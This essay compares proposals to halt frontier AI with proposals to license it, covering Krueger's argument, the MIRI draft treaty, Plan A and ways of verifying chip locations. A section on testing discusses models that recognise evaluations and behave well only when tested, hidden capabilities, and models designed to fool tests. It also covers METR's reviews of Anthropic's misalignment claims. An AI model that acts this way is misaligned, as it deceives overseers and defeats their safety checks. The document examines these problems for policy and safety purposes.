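Krueger concedes that finding the chips is a problem under any agreement, but continued production makes it harder. If factories shipped the equivalent of five million H100s a year and 1% went missing, someone could have 100,000 within two years, enough for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. If a shipment vanished in the United States, China would have to take America's word that it was really lost. Krueger expects that any such breakdown in monitoring would start an "enforcement clock", and that enforcement could quickly escalate to war.

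Even if inspectors knew where every chip was, they would still have to know what the chips were doing. Krueger doubts that even a ban on all further training would go far enough, because AI can become more powerful without further training. He compares a model to a person who learns no new concepts but receives better tools and instruction manuals. A laboratory could use a permitted model to write software that makes the same model more effective. Inspectors might forbid such requests, but a user could break a forbidden project into small, innocent-looking questions about mathematics and programming. Krueger suspects that hiding such work would be easier than detecting it.

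A government can also defect more quickly if its chips are still running, because it could renounce the treaty and put its data centres to forbidden work the same day. Engineers have proposed chips that block unauthorised work, but Krueger considers these designs immature and thinks the United States or China could probably find a way round them.

Almost all of these advantages come from removing the hardware. A treaty that capped training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP, or froze frontier training while leaving data centres open, would let the parties avoid arguing about safety tests but would have few of the other advantages. Krueger's title is therefore broader than his argument. Many people who call for a halt want something much milder than dismantling the hardware, and he gives them only one good reason to think their version would be easier to enforce than licensing.

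Removing the hardware has its own problems. Bodkin points out that a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants a halt, would control groups of chips as small as 16 H100-equivalents, yet has no way to catch developers who spread a training run over many small sites. He also asks where a ban on research would draw the line, since general work on algorithms, chip design and even computational neuroscience can advance AI. Scattered training would be impossible once the chips were gone, but governments would need time to collect them, and until then inspectors would face many of the tasks that a completed halt is supposed to remove. The dispute over which research to permit would continue even after that.

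### Can a test show that a model is safe?

Krueger calls AI testing "largely a matter of vibes." He argues that no existing set of tests would justify concluding that a system that passes them will not escape control. Rivalry between countries makes this worse, because each would favour tests that make its own models look good. Two rival countries could require every model to pass both countries' tests, but a developer can design a model to fool tests, and Krueger suspects that this is easier than designing tests that nobody can fool.

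Anthropic, a leading AI company, argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed this argument in May and did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion.

Anthropic tried again in August with its *Risk Report* (2026), which is built much like a safety case, with a hierarchy of claims. One of the main claims is that severe misalignment, a tendency to act against the developer's intentions, is "very unlikely" to run through all of a model's behaviour without the company knowing. Anthropic bases this on its experience with earlier models, its experience with deliberately adversarial training, the way it trained the models in question, and its tests of them. On each ground alone, it rates the problem as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The four grounds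 can combine to support a stronger conclusion if they would not all fail together. But a model that recognised tests and behaved well in them could make both the company's experience with earlier models and its tests of new ones misleading. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that they may have stronger hidden abilities.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the case for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not require any cuts. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk from the company's models had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's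 safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

This matters for licensing because the argument that a model is too weak to do great harm becomes less convincing as models get more capable. A regulator would then have to rely on the evidence about safeguards and training, which the reviewers found inadequate.

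METR had far better access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), which dealt with the risk from AI that automates research. METR again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. Under a treaty with a similar threshold, the US and Chinese governments would have to decide whether each other's models had crossed it, with less information and much more at stake.

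Inspectors might not even see the evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying that it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Much of this material was also ambiguous, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to interpret it. A Chinese inspector would presumably get less from Anthropic than a friendly American non-profit did, and would have more reason to be suspicious of whatever was missing.

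Other specialists describe similar limits. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) describes the company's use of fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. It sets out where each method falls short, and discusses the problem of models that realise they are being tested. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, goes further in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, finding no settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report good scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training made the models safer or just taught them to do well on the benchmarks.

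For now, Krueger is right that tests cannot certify a very capable model as safe. But Cotra concludes from the same weakness that the world will probably need shared technical standards, enforced internationally. She thinks companies and outside investigators should publish far more evidence so that somebody can write those standards. Her proposal would also help governments that distrust each other, since each could study the published evidence without relying on the other's judgment, though they would still lack any evidence that companies refuse to publish.

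A halt postpones the problem of standards. The parties would eventually have to agree on what counts as proof that it is safe to resume, and the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence makes scientific consensus on safety one of its conditions for resuming. But the parties could argue about proof for ten years without anyone training a more dangerous system in the meantime, whereas under licensing a wrong answer could put such a system into use.

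### Why does the politics of complying count, but not the politics of signing?

A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where Krueger also posted the essay, questioned his decision to set politics aside. On Krueger's account, regulation would fail because some government or company would choose to break the rules, but that looks like a political choice too. If Krueger may assume that governments somehow agree to a halt, the commenter asked, why may his opponents not assume that governments somehow comply with regulation? Regulation would then seem the better option, because it preserves more of the benefits of AI.

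Krueger replied that people who discuss what should happen are imagining a magic wand, and have to decide how powerful it is. His wand can get a policy of his choice adopted but can't control how people behave afterwards, so a good policy has to work even when people are tempted to cheat. He admitted that he hadn't worked this out to his own satisfaction.

Krueger's wand is a reasonable device, because two policies can be compared by how each would work once adopted, even if neither may be. But in this case it is hard to separate adopting a halt from maintaining it, because many of the reasons a government might have for refusing to sign would also tempt it to cheat or withdraw later. A country that fears losing its lead, for example, would still have that fear after signing. The commenter asked whether such incentives count when judging how hard a halt would be, and Krueger said that they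 do. If they do, the comparison has to include part of what he set aside as politics.

The same commenter also criticized the list of coherent positions, arguing that a person could believe regulation is harder to enforce than a halt and still prefer regulation because its other advantages are large enough. The commenter added that if Krueger's conclusion is only about enforcement, it is almost a tautology.

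Krueger has a partial defence in his essay. He is comparing ways of reducing risk to an acceptable level, and a policy's benefits don't matter if it isn't workable. But he gives no figure for an acceptable level, and he doesn't consider policies that would fall short of it and still do some good. Such policies can be the better choice. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 10% if governments do nothing. A halt would cut it to 1% but has a 5% chance of adoption. Regulation would cut it only to 6%, because it is harder to enforce, but has a 50% chance of adoption. Campaigning for the halt leaves an average risk of 9.55%, and campaigning for regulation leaves 8%. The halt becomes the better bet only if its chance of adoption rises above about 22%.

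A person with these beliefs could coherently hold the opinion Krueger left off his list, that stopping AI is too hard and governments should regulate it differently. Krueger could reply that a 6% risk of catastrophe is intolerable, which is true, but a 6% risk is still better than one of 8% or 10%.

### Should governments start with safety cases?

Bodkin proposes that governments require safety cases, with stricter demands for more dangerous abilities. The rules could begin in a place such as California, apply to the largest laboratories, and spread to other governments until there was enough support for international coordination. At first a failed safety case would block a model's release, and later it would block training. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) also see a role for safety cases in both companies' own rules and government regulation in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, so laboratories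 could gain practice with them before any law required them.

Bodkin reminds Krueger that Krueger co-wrote an influential paper on safety cases. He agrees that passing a few tests proves little when models can recognise tests or hide their abilities, but he sees this as a reason to demand much better evidence. He says laboratories currently give safety "scraps", and asks what would happen if they spent half their resources on building strong safety cases.

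Bodkin also expects regulation to keep development visible, because known companies would build the most capable systems and outsiders would examine the results, whereas under a pause the work would pass to rogue groups or secret state projects. Companies have made some progress on visibility. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. However, these arrangements are voluntary, and METR's heavily cut assessment appeared three weeks after Anthropic's announcement. Foreign governments may also never see much of what evaluators inside a company can see.

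Krueger responds to the fear of secret development by arguing that a government that has given up its chips and factories would need years to rebuild them, so a secret project could not get far quickly. This argument is convincing if dismantling is nearly complete, but much less so for a pause that leaves the data centres standing, since governments could then continue frontier work in secret on the same machines.

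The two men also disagree about timing. Bodkin thinks legislatures could pass mandatory standards soon enough to matter, while support for a hard pause is far from mature. He may be right about the pause, but his own approach would also take a long time. Neither California's law nor New York's lets officials block a model, and Congress may override both. A legislature that began with disclosure would have to strengthen its rules several times before officials could refuse permission for a training run.

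Gradual tightening works only if danger also grows gradually. Bodkin believes it does, because he sees models getting steadily better at writing software and doing AI research. Cotra is much less sure. She considers it highly uncertain whether AI that improves AI could suddenly produce systems able to overpower humanity, which makes it hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. Steady progress would let regulators learn from each generation of models and raise the standard in time, but after a sudden jump, the rules in force would be the ones written for much weaker systems.

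Bodkin and Krueger agree more than their titles suggest. Bodkin thinks steadily tightening standards is probably the best way to stop AI if the evidence shows it is unsafe. With today's evidence, a strict enough reviewer would refuse to approve a very capable model, and the developer would have to stop. But the chips would still exist, and so would foreign laboratories outside the reviewer's authority.

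### Can treaties and regulation support each other?

In a reply also posted on LessWrong, David Manheim says that he largely agrees with Krueger but objects to setting stopping against regulating, because he thinks treaties and domestic regulation address different problems. He argues that countries have little reason to harmonise their laws on fraud, discrimination or liability, and that an international body would be a clumsy way to enforce them. He also argues that domestic regulation cannot end a race between great powers, because no country can bind its rivals.

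Manheim adds research as a third component. Researchers can work out what to measure and build tools to measure it, regulators can make companies use those tools, and treaties can reduce the incentive to defect. He claims only that the three can support one another, not that most research, regulation or treaties would reduce risk. He thinks arguing over which is easier creates needless conflict.

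Krueger replied that he hadn't meant to set stopping against regulation. He thinks a halt is probably a precondition for any regulation that would slow AI significantly, and he edited the essay to make this clearer. The first of his coherent positions was originally that governments cannot regulate AI internationally "in any substantive way". He narrowed this to regulation that appreciably slows development or deployment in key areas. The change matters because governments could plausibly agree on many useful rules, such as common forms for reporting incidents, without slowing anyone down.

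He added that a halt "unlocks" regulation. As long as the race continues, a government may fear that strict rules on its own companies will hand the lead to a rival. If nobody could build stronger systems, each country could regulate AI according to its own values without that fear. This is plausible for rules that hold back the most capable models, but it is doubtful that other rules require a halt first, since the European Union has already passed a long law on AI while the race goes on. The most drastic halt would also leave less to regulate, because many AI services would disappear along with the chips.

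Manheim's view suggests that regulation could also make a later stop easier. A treaty to remove AI chips would need officials who can audit a data centre, trace shipments and understand what a training run looks like. A country that licensed frontier development would have to train such people anyway. If governments later decided to stop, they would already have inspectors and records. But by then some of the companies and officials involved might have a stake in keeping the licensing system, a danger that Manheim's account leaves out.

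### A claim about enforcement

Krueger has a good answer to people who reject a halt as impossible to verify but propose an international licensing treaty. They would have to explain how inspectors who cannot find hidden chips could judge what millions of visible ones are computing, and how rival governments would agree that a new model is safe. They might defend the treaty by showing that governments would be less tempted to cheat on it than on a halt, because each side could keep its most valuable AI.

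He offers much less of an answer to people who think that a halt would mean giving up too much, or that Washington and Beijing will never sign one. His argument also doesn't apply to national rules that remove part of the risk, because they don't depend on a rival's compliance in the same way. His conclusion is best read as conditional: if rival powers need an agreement that keeps the risk very low, they will find it easier to enforce one that removes the means of building frontier AI than one that supervises how those means are used. To recommend such an agreement, he would also need to show that it has a fair chance of adoption and is worth what countries would give up.

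## What would a treaty to stop AI contain?

How much people would give up under a treaty to stop AI, and how hard it would be to enforce, depend on its terms. The fullest set of terms comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen draft articles with a commentary on each. The agreement would ban large training runs and much AI research and put nearly all AI chips under inspection, but people could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues treat the numbers in the draft as best guesses and expect that real negotiators would divide its contents among several treaties.

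### Limits on training

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system for that ability, so the draft sets limits on training compute instead. Any unauthorised development beyond those limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, so nobody has to prove what a developer intended.

| Training run | Rule | What falls in this range |
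|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | About a week's work for 16 H100s |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring | Up to two years' work for 16 H100s |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | DeepSeek-V3 (about 3 × 10²⁴), DeepSeek-R1 (4 × 10²⁴), gpt-oss-120B (5 × 10²⁴) |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP, including any further training of an older model | Banned | Large upgrades to existing models |

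The three models in the table, two from the Chinese company DeepSeek and one from OpenAI, were close to the frontier in 2025, and anyone can download them. The draft would ban training equivalent models from scratch. The largest training runs of 2025 used 10²⁶ FLOP or more, at least 100 times the limit. The draft would also have banned training any model large enough to cross the thresholds in European or Californian law.

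Scher and colleagues chose such a low limit because nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a dangerous model, and because better algorithms will let a run of 10²⁴ FLOP produce a more capable model by the time a treaty takes effect. They would rather limit models' abilities, but those are too hard to predict before training.

The separate cap on post-training deals with models that have already been released. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and had released many of them openly. Governments cannot recall the openly released models, but they could stop people from making them much more capable.

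Runs in the middle range would need a kind of licence. The developer would have to show officials all its code and data before starting, and could use only techniques on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to give written permission at the site. A Brazilian bank that wanted to train a customer-service model with 5 × 10²² FLOP, about five weeks' work for 16 H100s, would need permission from both inspectors. Officials could also halt the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

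### Limits on chips and research

A company with 100,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three hours, so a limit on training would be hard to enforce if inspectors did not know where the chips were. Countries would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and bring it into a declared facility. The chips would still belong to their owners, who could use them remotely. Large data centres could stay where they are but would be inspected.

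A cluster just under the inspection threshold of 16 H100 chips would need about two years to complete a banned training run from scratch, but it could exceed the lower limit on upgrading an existing model in about ten weeks. Scher and colleagues consider this threshold hard to enforce already, though they say it might have to fall to eight chips.

Factories could keep making AI chips only if inspectors could track each chip to a declared facility. The treaty's governing council could also cap annual production, so that no country could stockpile enough chips to race ahead after leaving the treaty. Members could normally sell AI chips to one another, but sales to non-members would be refused by default, which would give countries a reason to join. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept the rules without formally becoming a party, as it already does with the nuclear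 non-proliferation treaty.

Better algorithms would keep improving models under any limit on compute, so the draft also restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across scattered sites, more efficient AI chips, and better ways to make those chips. Officials would allow some of this work under observation and ban the rest, along with funding, teaching or publishing it. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but see no other way to keep the limits on compute effective.

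Research on a particular application, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general abilities. That line would be hard to draw, because a better way to train a medical model may also be a better way to train a chatbot. The draft leaves such cases to a research division that can redraw the line as the field changes. Scientists could ask the division for a ruling, but work it permitted one year could become illegal the next.

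### What would remain legal

People could keep using today's chatbots and other existing models, and companies could keep selling access to them. Officials could also exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities they judged safe, even for runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft would therefore stop the development of better general-purpose AI but regulate specialised AI more like a licensing scheme, under which a maker of self-driving cars could get permission.

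Intelligence agencies and armed forces would get no general exemption. Inspectors could use less intrusive methods at sensitive sites, but they would still need to confirm that the computers there were not training forbidden models. If they could not confirm this at a facility, military or commercial, its AI chips would have to stay switched off.

### Who would decide, and what would happen to violators

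The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council. Its decisions would require consensus, so each could block any proposal, and each could also veto decisions by the technical body that ran the system day to day. In an emergency, the head of that body could change the compute limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Other countries could recommend amendments but could vote on them only if they joined the council.

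This arrangement reflects the power of the United States and China, but it weakens the formal procedure against the two countries that matter most. China would have to consent to a finding that it had broken the agreement, or to a short-notice inspection of a suspected site, because nothing in the draft excludes a member from decisions about its own conduct. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having the United States and China each independently monitor the other.

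The procedure could work as written against smaller countries. A government accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then order closer monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. If those failed, it could recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include sabotage by hacking, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware.

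A member could act alone, without waiting for the council's recommendation, if it had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence. In an emergency it could skip sanctions. It would have to explain its reasons publicly, keep the action proportionate and stop once the threat had gone, and the council would review the action afterwards. Other members would promise not to treat a justified strike as aggression. Countries outside the agreement could also be targets, but they would not have made that promise.

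A member could leave with twelve months' notice. During that year it would have to hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them unusable, and it would remain subject to Protective Actions after leaving. A government leaving to build superintelligence would have little reason to comply, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear weapons programme after it left the non-proliferation treaty. They suggest stronger measures negotiators could add, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's AI chips.

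### When the stop would end

The agreement would have no expiry date, and Scher and colleagues think it might have to last for decades. They suggest that governments could lift the restrictions once several conditions were met:

- Researchers have a record, built up over years, of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.
- Experts agree that the methods for aligning a superintelligence work.
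- Strong controls exist against misuse and against the spread of dangerous systems.
- A single, globally monitored project is ready to develop the technology cautiously.

Governments might also want answers to mass unemployment and to the concentration of power.

These conditions appear in the discussion accompanying the draft, not in its articles, so a country could not end the stop by proving to a court or a panel of scientists that they had been met. Because the council works by consensus, either the United States or China could keep the stop in place indefinitely. If one of them wanted to resume, it would have to persuade the other or withdraw from the treaty.

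One appendix sketches a possible six-stage route to the agreement. Scher and colleagues call this route a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation.

1. The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips.
2. Officials open secure channels, exchange confidential reports each year on their most consequential systems, and warn each other before major training runs.
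3. The two countries negotiate the limits and try out methods of checking compliance.
4. The full agreement takes effect, with other countries joining.
5. Governments and researchers work on alignment and on the social and political problems that superintelligence would create.
6. The world builds superintelligence safely.

The last stage makes the agreement a pause, though possibly a very long one. The early stages resemble ordinary diplomacy and would be useful even if the later ones never came. But nobody would have to stop training until stage four, and the appendix gives no dates. Scher and colleagues argue elsewhere in the paper that with every delay, more chips spread and models become more capable, which would make the final agreement harder to enforce. They judged in November 2025 that the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then. If the first three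 stages went slowly, it could be too weak by the time it took effect.

### Krueger's plan to dismantle the supply chain

Krueger would remove the hardware. His plan covers the advanced AI chips already in data centres, the factories that make them and the factories' specialised suppliers. The most important manufacturer is TSMC in Taiwan. Samsung and Intel are perhaps a few years behind it, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC is further behind. Making the most advanced chips requires extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print tiny patterns on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, using optics from the German company Zeiss. The plan also covers the mines at Spruce Pine, North Carolina, which supply very pure raw material to the chip industry.

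Most of these sites are in the United States or in places friendly to it, so Krueger thinks governments could shut them easily if they wanted to. He still favours an international commitment that lets countries check on one another, and suggests that an agreement between the United States and China might be enough to bring in the rest. Governments could buy out the companies and pay people who hand in unregistered chips, perhaps well above the market price. They might also have to watch the industry's former employees to make sure nobody restarts it in secret. Krueger says this would not require anything close to mass surveillance.

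Krueger expects that reversing a decade of progress in AI hardware would cause consumers to lose little except AI, because, he argues, phones and laptops have not improved much in recent years. One reader replied that the costs could not be judged without knowing the scope. The reader asked whether Krueger meant to close TSMC entirely, who would make phones and laptops if so, and whether closing the mines would end production of everything that needs high-quality silicon.

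The complaint is fair. Scher and colleagues point out that some of the processes that produce AI chips also produce smartphone chips, although inspectors can easily tell the finished chips apart. A government could therefore destroy AI chips without affecting existing phones, but if it closed the most advanced factories, the makers of new phones would have to use older technology. If it instead left the factories open and banned them from making AI chips, inspectors would have to keep watching them, and a country that broke the agreement could restart production much sooner. Krueger's estimates of the cost to consumers and of the security gained may each be right, but perhaps for different versions of his plan.

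### Why the MIRI draft keeps the chips

Scher and colleagues considered dismantling AI chips and the factories that make them. They accept that the main advantage would be a longer warning if a country broke the agreement, since rebuilding could take a decade or more. They kept the chips because they think inspectors can track them and verify how people use them. If so, the extra time is not clearly worth the loss of every service that runs on AI chips. They also wanted an agreement that governments might sign, and they admit that they may not have found the best balance. If inspectors could not prevent smuggling from the factories, they would fall back on banning the production of new AI chips.

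Scher and colleagues also assumed that existing models were fairly safe to run. They wrote that, as of August 2025, those models did not obviously seem able to speed up work on superintelligence substantially. That is less certain now, since METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July 2026 models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated AI research. Under the draft, data centres could keep running such models, and inspectors would have to ensure that nobody used them for forbidden research. Scher and colleagues say this is much harder than detecting a new training run. Each new generation of models therefore strengthens Krueger's case for removing the chips, unless governments also withdraw the strongest existing models.

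### Treaties that stop only when something looks wrong

In 2025, Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a milder design, a "conditional AI safety treaty" that would let frontier development continue under international supervision. Developers above a set compute threshold would have to submit to audits of their models, security and management. An international network of government AI safety institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, would oversee the audits and could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable.

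A treaty based on audits would be closer to licensing than to a stop, because a developer that satisfied the auditors could proceed at any scale. Governments might sign it more readily, since they would give up nothing unless the auditors found a danger. But it would work only as well as the audits, and METR's reviews of Anthropic show how little even a well-informed evaluator can establish about a frontier model. The institutes doing the audits would have to decide on weak evidence whether to order a pause. Each institute would also belong to a government with an interest in the result.

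Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues proposed a "Compute Pause Button" the same year. Tamper-proof limits inside chips would prevent very large training runs, a tracking system would follow chips from factory to user, and governments would control sales and production. Several kinds of treaty could use this system. The safety institutes could use it to enforce a pause after a bad audit, and MIRI's council could use it to enforce a permanent limit. The system would take years to develop and install, so governments that wanted the option of a sudden halt would have to start building it well before they agreed on when to use it.

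### Plan A: a slower path to superintelligence

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, lays out a plan for slowing AI down in the form of a year-by-year story. The non-profit is best known for *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario in which AI development ends badly. It recommends the new scenario, which it calls Plan A, rather than predicting it. In the story, American and Chinese leaders delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the project believes that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. The lead author, Thomas Larsen, once worked at MIRI, according to the project's staff biographies.

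In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote small parts of the scenario, explains how the agreement would work. The United States and China would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, find nearly all the existing ones, and move them to data centres that both sides could audit. Each country would keep regulating its own companies. Other countries would get a share of the benefits and access to the AI, but little say.

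So far this resembles MIRI's design, but the limit would rise over time. From the early 2030s companies could train steadily more capable models, up to a ceiling that both governments would raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s they would pause at models about as capable as the most brilliant humans. Huge numbers of these systems would then work on alignment inside sealed data centres, monitored by people and other AI systems. This monitoring is essential because nobody would yet know whether the systems could be trusted. Once researchers were confident that they had solved alignment, perhaps around 2040, superintelligence could follow.

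The plan's schedule is short because its authors doubt that any agreement between rivals would last much longer. They also estimate that a country could hide about 1.5% of its chips and might use them to build a dangerous system after somewhat more than a decade. Meanwhile, chips and algorithms would keep improving until someone could train such a system on modest equipment. MIRI would address that last problem by restricting research. Plan A would instead require researchers to publish their methods, so that no company or country could gain much from a secret discovery. It would also steer developers towards making progress by using more compute, which inspectors can see. However, hidden projects could also use the published discoveries, which can't be withdrawn.

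Plan A could also include safeguards against the agreement breaking down. Each country might hold a switch that disabled the other's new data centres, or the two might build them in third countries, where a rival could destroy them without attacking the owner's territory. MIRI's draft makes such safeguards optional, but they matter more to Plan A, which would allow far more powerful models and many more chips.

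*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique published online, objects that Plan A has no procedure for making decisions. The plan describes in detail how the United States and China would see what each other's computers were doing, but not how they would settle a disagreement. It is unclear, for example, whether the ceiling would stay where it was if American officials thought it safe to raise and Chinese officials did not. MIRI's rule of consensus is at least clear that nothing would change without agreement. A deadlock would be more dangerous under Plan A, because the plan relies on reaching its goal before the agreement falls apart.

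Some readers asked why countries willing to go this far would not dismantle the chip supply chain. Someone from the project's side replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that it carried a risk. If both countries had vast numbers of chips in supervised data centres, a secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little advantage. If the world had given up its chips, the same project might be the only one able to advance, and it could take the lead while governments were still negotiating over how to resume. Dismantling the supply chain would, however, make it less likely that a secret project had enough chips to begin with.

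| Design | What it bans | What stays legal | Who decides | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, large upgrades to older models, large unmonitored chip clusters, much research on general-purpose AI | Existing models, small training runs, supervised medium runs, exempted specialised AI | The United States and China, by consensus | No fixed date; both must agree to lift the limits |
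| Krueger's dismantling plan | Advanced AI chips and the means of making them | Phones, laptops and other computing, though the boundary is unclear | Governments that join, above all the United States and China | Not specified |
| Conditional treaty | Development above a compute threshold without audits, or after an order to pause | Development that passes the audits | A network of national AI safety institutes | A pause ends when the risk becomes acceptable |
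| Plan A | Models above a rising ceiling, and large-scale AI computing outside audited data centres | Increasingly capable models below the ceiling, and open research | The United States and China jointly, with no set way to resolve a deadlock | Superintelligence around 2040, if researchers have solved alignment |

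## Could anyone check and enforce a stop?

All four designs in the table above require someone to know where the world's AI chips are and, unless governments destroy them, what the chips are being used for. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides this work into three problems: finding the chips that already exist, keeping track of new ones, and preventing the misuse of chips that inspectors can see. For each problem, Koopmanschap and Barten ask how small a cluster can be before enforcement fails.

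A review of eight sets of proposals found that most of the detail concerns chips already under inspection. But the reviewers expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, because a small secret site gives inspectors little to notice. MIRI's draft would also restrict research, so its inspectors would have to detect forbidden experiments too. Any agreement also needs a way to respond to violators.

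### Finding the chips that already exist

Members would begin by declaring their chips, and inspectors would compare the declarations with sales records, which should account for most of the stock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. However, Epoch AI had identified the buildings that house only 15% of the chips. It was looking for large sites and relying on public sources, and governments could demand far better records.

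Inspectors would also search for the buildings. Chips turn electricity into heat, so inspectors could recognise a large data centre by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or big water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on a building of 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the sort of chillers found on hospitals and hotels. A hundred fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

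The researcher Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in his sample but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten base their estimate of what satellites can detect on this single study, and they note that intelligence agencies may do better. Electricity records are of limited use because, although a steady load of 10 megawatts is easy to see, cryptocurrency mines, paper mills and chemical plants have steady loads too.

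### What could a hidden cluster do?

Suppose that an H100 can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and that a training run uses 40% of that capacity. Sixteen of them then perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. They reach 10²² FLOP, the point at which MIRI's draft starts to require approval, in about 18 days. They reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the point at which it bans training, in about five years. (The shorter times given earlier for the draft, a week and two years, fit a faster assumption: less precise arithmetic, which roughly doubles an H100's speed, and 50% use.)

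The same assumptions give these times for larger clusters:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | What an outsider might notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | About 16 kilowatts | 5 years | 500 years | Almost nothing |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | 9½ months | 80 years | A container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 1 month | 8 years | Chillers like a hospital's |
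| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 3 days | 9½ months | Cooling towers or large chiller plants |
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | 7 hours | 1 month | A very large site that is difficult to hide |

Sixteen chips pose little threat to a ban on training models from scratch. They would take five years to train a model with a third of the compute used for DeepSeek-V3, which anyone can already download. But the draft sets a lower limit on upgrading existing models, and at the same rate the chips would exceed it in six months.

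A cluster of 1,000 chips is a much bigger problem for MIRI's design, because it could complete a banned run in a month and satellites would probably miss it. Satellites are better suited to enforcing a looser limit. Two of the eight proposals set their ceiling at 10²⁷ FLOP, which a cluster of 10,000 chips would need about eight years to reach. A lower limit gives more protection against dangerous models, but only if inspectors can find sites that look like any other commercial building. If better algorithms reduce the compute that a dangerous model needs, inspectors will eventually have to find such sites even under a loose limit.

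All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the larger ones would be hard to hide.

A secret site still needs builders, electricians and engineers, and some of them may talk. Aaron Scher, who also worked on MIRI's draft, thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work are the most likely ways to catch a covert project. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He suggests governments could also offer asylum to a whistleblower's family.

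A government running a secret project would try to silence whistleblowers. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider having every employee visit the inspectors for the same length of time, so that nobody can tell who reported something. They concede that this may be impractical for a company like TSMC, which has around 100,000 employees. It would be easier at a small laboratory, but inspectors would have no list of the employees at a secret military laboratory.

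### Keeping track of new chips

New chips should be easier to control because few companies can make them. Three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that joins the memory to the processor. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and track it to a declared data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today, and that governments could halt production if tracking failed.

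Chips are most likely to go missing between the factory and the data centre. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a tracking system that always lost track of the same small share of chips would lose far more computing power each year.

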